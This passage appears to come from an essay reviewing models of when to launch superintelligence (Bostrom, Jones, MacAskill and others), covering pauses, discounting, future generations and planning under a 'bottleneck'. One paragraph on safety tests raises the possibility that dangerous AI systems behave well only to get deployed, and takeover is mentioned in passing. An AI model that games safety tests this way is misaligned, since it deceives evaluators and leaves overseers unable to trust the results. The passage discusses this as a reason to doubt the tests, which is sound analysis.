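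A less obvious problem is that Bostrom's model makes short delays look about three times as deadly as they are. It uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives the right average lifespan but far too many deaths in the next few years. Bostrom also reports that 170,000 people die every day, which is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At that rate, his formula gives a wait of about 11 years instead of eight months. The true answer would be a little lower, because today's population would age and its death rate would rise.

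By contrast, slow clinical trials and other weak links would hardly affect the best launch date. If death rates stayed the same for 20 years after a successful launch, the benefit would be much smaller, but the best wait would grow only from eight months to about ten, because those 20 years would follow the launch whenever it happened.

Individuals would also want different launch dates. With an initial risk of 50% falling by 10% a year, the formula gives a wait of about four months for someone with ten years left to live and nearly 13 years for someone with 60 years left. Poor and sick people have less to lose from an early launch, so Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier date. A later date would be better if living beyond about 70 added little to a life, but he rejects that idea because it probably reflects the illness and loneliness that now come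 with old age.

### A fast approach and a short pause

In the more detailed models, Bostrom separates the time it takes to build a system from any pause before people use it widely. He expects safety research to speed up once the system exists, because researchers can study it directly and get its help. Under one set of assumptions, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. An initial risk of 20% would then be about 14% after 3.6 months, 10.5% after 1.3 years and 8% after 6.3 years. The best pause is 1.3 years, because the next five years of research would lower the risk by less than three percentage points.

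If people can also speed up development, it is often best to do so. Suppose the system would normally take ten years to build, and the risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year until then. The best plan is to build it at once, if possible, and pause for 1.3 years before launching it, 8.7 years early. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by which he means fast development followed by a pause before launch.

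The argument for a pause at that stage is good, but the argument for hurrying to reach it is weaker because it depends on the invented burst of safety progress. If a finished system were no easier to make safe than its predecessors, there would be no special reason to rush towards it. A finished system might also be more dangerous to keep, since someone could steal it or use it secretly. Bostrom thinks the world's death rate is more likely to rise around that time than to fall sharply, which favours a shorter pause.

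He also models safety tests. Each time research cuts the risk by a fifth, the system takes a test that it fails with a probability equal to its true risk. A system with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so the tests are better at identifying terrible systems than moderately dangerous ones. The best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and late after repeated failures. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. But the model assumes that dangerous systems don't try to pass. If they behaved well only to get deployed, as Carlsmith worries they might, repeated passes would be much weaker evidence of safety.

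Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could be worse than none. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again. A national ban that exempted defence could move AI development into military programmes, and an international ban could leave it to the countries least willing to cooperate. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, progress might be explosive afterwards. Enforcement could require an oppressive system of control, and a temporary ban could become permanent.

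He worries least about a pause in which the leading developer uses its own lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates that today's leads are a few months. That might be long enough for the most productive part of the pause he describes, but not for the year after it, unless competitors also agreed to stop.

One commenter replies that many of these dangers come from pauses that fail, so they don't count against a pause that works. This is fair, but governments have to choose between policies that might fail. Bostrom's list is more useful as a guide to designing a pause than as a reason to reject one, and he says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy.

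### Would it be acceptable to kill 97% of people?

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of people who die. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that the simplest model would then also accept killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find this monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to a 97% chance of extinction, because the survivors could have descendants.

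Bostrom replied that calling a 97% risk acceptable would be misleading. The model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy, and it leaves out fairness and the declining value of extra years. He added that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the results are the same, and that a lottery would leave people with extremely unequal lives.

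The commenter answered that the timing models also allow high risks. With an initial risk of 50% falling by 5% a year, the launch in the basic model comes while the risk is still 32%. Bostrom's reply defends the paper's claims well, but the objection still shows that average life expectancy is a poor guide to what a society may do, even for someone who cares only about people alive today.

Other critics object that the paper leaves out future generations. Jan Kulveit, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that existing people want things a count of healthy years doesn't include, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom agreed. He said he was examining one part of a more complicated morality, without endorsing the person-affecting view as correct, and had left the rest for possible future work. He noted that concern for children favours a later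 launch, but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one.

It is unclear how much people care about distant generations. One critic points to rules that require nuclear waste to stay contained for hundreds of years, while a defender of the paper cites a survey in which people, when asked directly, didn't regard extinction as uniquely bad.

However, even weak concern for future generations justifies a much longer delay. The commenter who raised the 97% objection also reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20% falling by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to about 1,000, and the chance of extinction would fall from 19% to 6%. The delay can be this much longer because waiting past the best date for living people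 at first reduces their life expectancy very little. This is a stronger objection to haste than the complaint that the paper starts from the wrong moral theory.

Another objection is that people might live much longer without superintelligence. In his paper, Bostrom accepts that this would matter a great deal. If people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years. In the scenario with a 1.3-year pause, an initial risk of 50% would justify waiting 6.3 years if death rates fell to their lowest level as soon as the system existed. The justified wait would be about 15 years if people also discounted the future at 1.5% instead of 3%.

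A critic complains that the paper models safety progress in detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Others suggest cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom replied that progress in either would justify a slower approach. He thinks there is some chance that existing freezing methods work, but hardly anyone uses them, and research on ageing has been slow. He also pointed out that a war or an engineered pandemic could kill many people during a long wait, even if humanity recovered. These doubts are reasonable, but they don't replace an estimate, and a society that wanted to delay superintelligence could spend far more on medicine.

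### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) begins with income instead of lifespan. Jones imagines that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for every year of use, a figure he admits is made up. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times an average person's yearly consumption. The expected loss from using AI for another year is therefore 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, while the gain is 10%. If the yearly risk were 2%, the expected loss would be 12%, and society shouldn't use the AI at all.

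At a risk of 1% a year, people should stop once a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption. The timing depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which also appears in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and people stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times as rich and have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, and they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.

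In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when society adopts AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| Curvature (γ) | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10% and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

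When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies barely more risk than rapid growth does, because people are already fairly close to the most utility that consumption can provide. Longer lives can justify a large risk in Jones's model, because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Bostrom's model accepts so much risk because most of the benefit also comes from longer lives.

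In Jones's model, discounting the future less can lower or raise the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite consumption without lengthening lives, and γ is 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3%, because more of the future is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, it rises from 30% to 91%, because every future generation would live longer too.

The 91% is the most risk worth taking if the only alternative is never to use AI, so it need not contradict *Astronomical Waste*. If waiting made AI safer, a society that cared so much about the future would have even more reason to wait, and Jones acknowledges that delay might then be best. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends the model to include choices about pausing. According to a 2025 correction, a pause is best in some cases.

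Jones also notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk than his figures imply.

### What the answer depends on

The formula for living people can also describe the interests of all future generations. For them, the only downside of waiting is the existential risk from everything except AI, because humanity can continue even though individuals die. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that makes a similar comparison. The next table assumes that this risk is 0.1% a year and that a successful launch ends it.

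| Initial risk, and how fast it falls | Living people, Bostrom's death rate (2.5%) | Living people, present death rate (0.8%) | All future generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, falling 10% a year | No wait | No wait | 16 years |
| 20%, falling 1% a year | No wait | No wait | 79 years |
| 20%, falling 10% a year | 8 months | 11 years | 29 years |
| 20%, falling 50% a year | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 7 years |
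| 50%, falling 10% a year | 9.4 years | 19 years | 38 years |

The moral disagreement matters most when safety improves slowly. If the risk falls by 1% a year, people who count only the living should launch immediately, while those who also count future people should wait for most of a century. If it falls by 50% a year, both groups should wait several years. Nobody has measured this rate, and it could be close to zero if companies used a delay to make their systems more powerful instead of safer.

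The last column also depends on how much superintelligence would reduce other dangers. If it wouldn't reduce them, future generations would gain almost nothing from an early launch, and it would be best to wait for as long as safety kept improving. If the other dangers were ten times as high, at 1% a year, the wait would fall from 29 years to about eight years. So someone who gives full weight to future generations could favour haste only if the world without superintelligence were very dangerous or safety research had almost stopped making progress.

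## Can planners use the idea of a bottleneck?

Only a few governments and companies will decide when to launch superintelligence. Foundations, ministries and researchers face smaller decisions, such as which problems to work on first and how much money to keep for later. The idea of a transition bottleneck can guide those decisions if four conditions hold. Planners must be able to tell roughly when the dangerous period begins and ends, their actions now must change the odds of getting through it, the effects must last, and using the idea must lead them to do something that ordinary risk management wouldn't. Ordinary risk management means listing the dangers, estimating how likely and harmful each one is, spending money where it prevents the most harm, and repeating this every year or so.

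MacAskill (2020) points out in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* that if nobody could reduce the risk, however high it was, a time of perils would interest historians but would be irrelevant to anyone deciding what to do.

### Which problems can wait?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, lists "grand challenges" that planners might face. These are developments that could make present and future lives much better or worse depending on how people handle them. They include AI takeover, coups, new weapons, the rights of digital minds, the ownership of resources in space, competition that rewards the most reckless country, and AI that makes it harder to tell what is true. Some are opportunities, such as sharing great wealth widely or using AI to negotiate agreements that people couldn't reach alone.

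People could manage these problems more easily if they were spread over a century. To show the effect of speed, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that the events of 1925 to 2025 had taken only ten years. In this compressed decade, the atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought the participants would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course if they'd had to decide within 24 hours.

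Planners who work only on alignment would neglect any problem that arrives before AI can help with it. Someone who used moderately advanced AI to seize power, for example, would then control the superintelligence that might otherwise have restored the balance. The argument for working only on alignment is that if alignment fails, nothing else will matter, and if it succeeds, superintelligence can solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for problems that will probably arrive late, such as nanotechnology, and for work that AI may soon do much better, such as searching for new drugs.

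Planners also can't postpone a problem if the chance to solve it will disappear early. Treaties take years to negotiate, officials serve for years at a time, and the rules countries adopt now for autonomous weapons may last into the intelligence explosion. Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them, but a country that had already won would have no incentive to share.

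If the value of resources to a country rises with their square root, half of the resources are worth 71% as much as all of them. Each country should then accept an equal split until its chance of winning everything passes 71%. The countries would therefore need to agree before either becomes that confident, which could happen well before superintelligence arrives.

Sorting problems this way can put a smaller problem that will soon become impossible to solve ahead of a larger one that AI will help with later, whereas ordinary risk management would put the largest preventable harm first. The method works whether or not the danger ever ends, because it depends only on the order in which problems, opportunities and useful AI arrive. Its main weakness is that planners have to predict that order. They also have to assume that the AI will be trustworthy and that governments will use it. In 2025,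 MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that British and American civil servants doing sensitive work couldn't easily use the best publicly available models, and recommended removing such obstacles early.

Planners also need to know when the period has begun. If each advance is modest, people may never agree that anything unusual is happening, so MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest choosing a trigger in advance, such as AI having automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. This is hard to measure. When AI takes over half of a researcher's tasks, the researcher can spend the whole day on the other half, so a survey of working hours would show no automation. A workable trigger would have to use a fixed list of tasks. Planners would still not know how long the period will last. A forum post, *Timelines to what?*, considers the idea of a single "crucial year" and suggests that the important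 decisions could take much more or much less time.

### Should altruists spend now or save?

Someone who wants to improve the distant future can spend money now or invest it for later generations. At a return of 5% a year above inflation, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. MacAskill therefore argued for saving unless the present is unusually influential. He measured a period's influence by the expected good that a given amount of money or work can do if used directly rather than invested. In his version of the "hinge of history" claim, we are among the most influential people who will ever live, even though an astronomical number of people will follow us.

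He thought this very unlikely. If 100 trillion people are still to come, a random person has a 1 in 100 million chance of being among the million most influential. Raising that chance to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance gives a factor of about three, and the evidence for a hinge of history consisted of informal arguments.

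History seemed to support the same conclusion. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves, accepted slavery and knew nothing about most existential risks, so we would want that person to have passed money on to us. Our descendants may feel the same about us, since they will probably understand science and ethics better than we do.

Mogensen replies in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (2022) that the calculation assumes humanity will survive and spread through the galaxy, whereas people who call the present a hinge of history usually mean that our survival is in doubt. If there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last, a random one of them has at least a 1 in 77,000 chance of being among the million most influential people from now on. That is about 13 trillion times the figure MacAskill gave for a future with a trillion trillion people. Mogensen is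 right that the starting probability needn't be tiny. But in his example, nearly all of that probability comes from the possibility that nobody will live after us, in which case we would rank among the most influential mainly because there would be no later people to compare us with.

Mogensen also finds the line between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investment but seems to count spreading better values as spending. Training alignment researchers could be either, so a planner who followed the advice to invest might do much the same work as one who didn't.

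Planners only have to compare the present with times to which they could realistically pass money. If the arrival of superintelligence settles most of the future, money saved until then can do little to change it. At a return of 5%, a yearly chance of about 5% that this happens cancels the whole gain from interest. Anyone who expects superintelligence within ten years needs another reason to save, such as the hope that people will soon understand the problem much better.

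By March 2025 MacAskill had changed his mind. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had informally compared predictions that treat the present as an ordinary time, in which broad trends will continue, with predictions based on the mechanisms at work in each case. The predictions based on mechanisms had done better on COVID-19, solar power and AI. He also argued that the next five to ten years are special because AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He acknowledged that superforecasters didn't share many of his views.

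A good record of predicting AI progress is evidence that the transition is near, but much weaker evidence that anyone can influence it or that the influence will last.

Planners shouldn't necessarily concentrate on the earliest possible date for the transition, even if it might come soon. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, considers three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. If this happens early, fewer people will be working to reduce the risk of AI takeover and that risk will probably be higher, so each person may be able to reduce it more. But preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows would be good.

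MacAskill and Taylor each estimated how good that future would be as a share of the best possible one. They multiplied together the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and avoiding later failures of moral reflection or compromise.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
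|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 21% | 4.4% |
| 2035 | 27% | 6.8% |
| 2045 | 16% | 4.3% |

(Taylor's published total for 2045 is 14%, but her four figures multiply to 16%.)

The estimates for 2027 are lower than those for 2035 mainly because a sudden transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. The estimates for 2045 are also lower than those for 2035, because China is more likely to lead by then, and both Taylor and MacAskill think its government would share power less widely. A project in the 2027 case would have to reduce the risk of takeover by about 1.3 times as many percentage points as one in the 2035 case to be worth as much on Taylor's figures, or about 1.5 times as many on MacAskill's.

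MacAskill and Taylor think researchers and policymakers who already know the field could plausibly manage this. Funders should give more weight to 2035, because new organisations take time to grow. People trying to improve the future rather than prevent takeover should aim at dates more than ten years away. But MacAskill and Taylor admit that the earliest date might have come out best if they had made the estimates on a different day.

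Planners can divide their money among several possible dates. If each doubling of the money spent on a scenario reduces its risk by the same amount, the best share for each scenario is proportional to its probability multiplied by the value of the future it would lead to. If 2027 and 2035 were the only possibilities and were equally likely, the best share for 2027 would be 39% using MacAskill's figures and 44% using Taylor's. If 2027 were three times as likely as 2035, the shares would be 66% and 70%. In this example, the probability of each date affects the budget much more than the choice between MacAskill's and Taylor's figures does.

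### What to aim for afterwards

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), also by MacAskill, proposes an aim for the period after the transition. A society in viatopia is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. Similarly, people lost in the wilderness can head for higher ground to get a better view before they know where they should end up. One version of viatopia is the "long reflection" that MacAskill and Ord proposed earlier, a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what kind of society would be best.

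MacAskill rejects utopianism, the approach of designing an ideal society and aiming straight for it, because many past utopias now look like dystopias. He also thinks it isn't enough to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which the philosopher Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering" and the futurist Kevin Kelly called "protopianism". He thinks we can't use that approach to decide whether to speed up AI to cure disease or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

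Viatopia doesn't settle that choice as easily as he implies, because his provisional list of things that would help almost any society includes both material abundance and a very low risk of catastrophe, which conflict here. The best argument for caution comes from his further condition that a wide range of futures should stay possible. Humanity can make up for most delays but can't undo a permanent loss, although a delay is a permanent loss for people who die waiting. Someone solving problems one at a time could apply the same condition.

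Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* uses Popper's criticism of historicism against longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future. Historicism, in Popper's sense, is the belief that a powerful enough method can answer questions about the course of human affairs that the people involved would otherwise have to work out for themselves. The essay applies this criticism to a mathematical theory of value that MacAskill fitted to moral intuitions. The criticism would also apply to a detailed blueprint for viatopia, but much less to a society in which people keep arguing and can change direction. Responding to MacAskill, Charbel Raphael suggests combining local experiments, a budget for urgent problems, and viatopia as a shared aim.

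Viatopia is useful to planners mainly because it describes what the end of a bottleneck might look like. People could at least partly check whether the risk of catastrophe was low, countries had reliable ways to avoid war, and debate was open. Keeping society in that state would be harder. If each of 200 countries had an independent 99% chance of respecting an agreement for a century, the chance that all of them would respect it would be only about 13%. A long reflection would therefore need some way to restrain countries that broke the agreement, and whoever had that power could also end the debate.

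### A treaty on space resources

The four tests are easier to apply to a particular policy. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a country that captured much of the rest could become far more powerful than any other without attacking anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest restricting claims to this light, perhaps only once an intelligence explosion has begun or the space economy has reached 1% of the size of the Earth's economy. Suppose governments sign such a treaty now, and it expires unless they renew it every ten years.

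Statisticians could measure the 1% threshold fairly well if governments agreed in advance whether to count things like satellite television. But after passing it, the space economy would need fewer than seven more doublings to match the Earth's current economy. That would take almost seven years if space industry doubled every year, but only 20 months if it doubled every three months, so governments would have to finish negotiating well before the threshold. They would also have no comparable measure of when it was safe to lift the restrictions.

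A treaty signed now could change the odds, because no country yet knows who would gain most from a race. It would make a grab for resources clearly illegal, and other countries would then be more likely to resist while they still could, though the treaty couldn't physically stop anyone. The effect is probably modest, and weakest against a country already strong enough to ignore the others.

The renewal clause reduces the danger of making a bad rule permanent, but the treaty might expire just when countries needed it. With a 90% chance of renewal each time, it would have a 59% chance of being renewed five times in a row. Expiry would do little harm if nobody could reach the resources yet, but if one country could, the harm might be permanent, and that country would have a strong reason to block renewal. Letting a simple majority renew the treaty would remove the veto, though powerful countries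 might then refuse to join. Even a temporary treaty could have effects that lasted millions of years after it expired, if it delayed the first claims until governments had agreed on a fair way to share space.

Ordinary risk management would probably give the treaty low priority, since hardly anyone now earns money from resources beyond Earth's orbit. The idea of a bottleneck makes the treaty more urgent by setting a deadline. But the argument for urgency depends mainly on the premise that early claims may be permanent. It doesn't require a period of unusual danger followed by safety, although permanent ownership would matter less if civilisation were about to end.

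### The case against the idea

The value of getting through a time of perils depends heavily on how long it lasts and how much risk remains afterwards, and planners can't observe either directly. Suppose after superintelligence arrives, the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01% per century. A century without one would raise the probability of the lower figure only from 50% to 53%, and it would take about 44 such centuries to reach 99%. People would have to rely on other evidence, such as whether their defences worked in tests and whether rival countries had stopped building new weapons. Some of it would come from AI systems that people weren't yet sure they could trust.

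Planners who wrongly decided that the danger was over might abandon their precautions. There might also be several bottlenecks in a row, and a foundation that had spent everything on the first would have nothing left for the next.

There may be no particular year in which the danger begins if AI's effects spread only as fast as organisations adapt, as Kapoor and colleagues expect, or if people lose influence a little at a time. A planner who waited for a single trigger could then act too late. Planners would do better to watch several quantities, such as the share of national income that people earn by working, and decide in advance what to do when each one reaches a certain level.

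Talk of a unique emergency can also help people who want power. In the third century BC, Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer the rival Chinese states quickly, calling the opportunity "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill cites this as an example of how easily people overrate the importance of their own time. Qin conquered the other states, and although its dynasty collapsed about 15 years later, the ideal of a single empire shaped China for two thousand years. Li Si may have been partly right about the moment, but his advice also served the king's ambition.

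Leaders who believe everything depends on the next few years have an excuse to cut short debate, rush safety tests or put all AI development into one project. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a single project might reduce the pressure to cut corners but could increase the risk of a few people seizing power. Emergency powers are supposed to end with the emergency, but nobody could easily prove that this one was over. The powers would need a fixed expiry date, and someone other than the people holding them would have to decide whether to renew them.

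### Planning without a single emergency

Adaptive planning depends less on knowing when the danger will begin or end. Planners choose actions that would help in many possible futures, decide what evidence would make them change course, and keep enough money and staff to do so. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend much of this. They favour measures that improve decisions in general, targeted measures that look good across many futures, and institutions that can deal with unforeseen problems. MacAskill had earlier given another reason for flexibility: long-term plans are unreliable during rapid change because nobody can predict the technologies they depend on.

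General resilience is the ability to withstand a shock whatever its cause. Stocks of protective equipment, ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air and systems that detect new pathogens would help against both natural and engineered pandemics, but they would do little to stop a permanent dictatorship. Adaptive planning relies on learning from mistakes, so it works poorly if the first serious mistake is irreversible.

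*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) treats superintelligence as part of a danger that recurs as science advances. Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, expects that someone will eventually discover a "recipe for ruin", a simple and cheap method that would let a small group with ordinary education and resources cause a catastrophe. Aligned superintelligence might bring this closer, since a perfectly obedient system could help a doomsday cult. He thinks the basic problem is how much power such a system gives whoever directs it, whether a person or the system itself.

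Whether a discovery is a recipe for ruin depends partly on what people have done beforehand. A pathogen that would devastate one population may be harmless to an immune one, so early work on defences could make some discoveries much less dangerous. Nielsen fears that other recipes may be extremely hard to defend against in any circumstances. The only protection might then be to stop the research that leads to them.

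Nielsen quotes John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that there is no cure for progress and that the only safeguard seemed to be "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". This advice is sensible only if people can survive some wrong decisions. If each decision has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance of getting 1,000 right in a row is 37%. If people could correct nine out of ten mistakes before they became fatal, the chance of surviving all 1,000 decisions would be 90%.

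Like people who describe a bottleneck, Nielsen thinks the present is unusually urgent. He writes that he would probably leave the problem to future generations if superintelligence were not on the horizon. He disagrees with people who think everything will be fine as long as AI doesn't escape human control.

These approaches support many of the same actions. Better defences against disease, careful testing of AI, officials who know how to use it, and institutions that can check one another's power would all be useful whether there is one bottleneck, several or none. Most would be worth having even if superintelligence were decades away. The idea of a bottleneck is most useful when a decision will be hard to reverse and the chance to influence it will soon disappear, as with an agreement made before anyone has won to share power. Planners can set a deadline for each of these decisions without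 believing that these decisions will all fall within one decisive period.

The approaches differ more on what to do once aligned superintelligence exists. A planner who was confident that the bottleneck had passed might close the programmes that monitor for new pathogens and spend the emergency reserves on something else, while one who expected more recipes for ruin would keep both.
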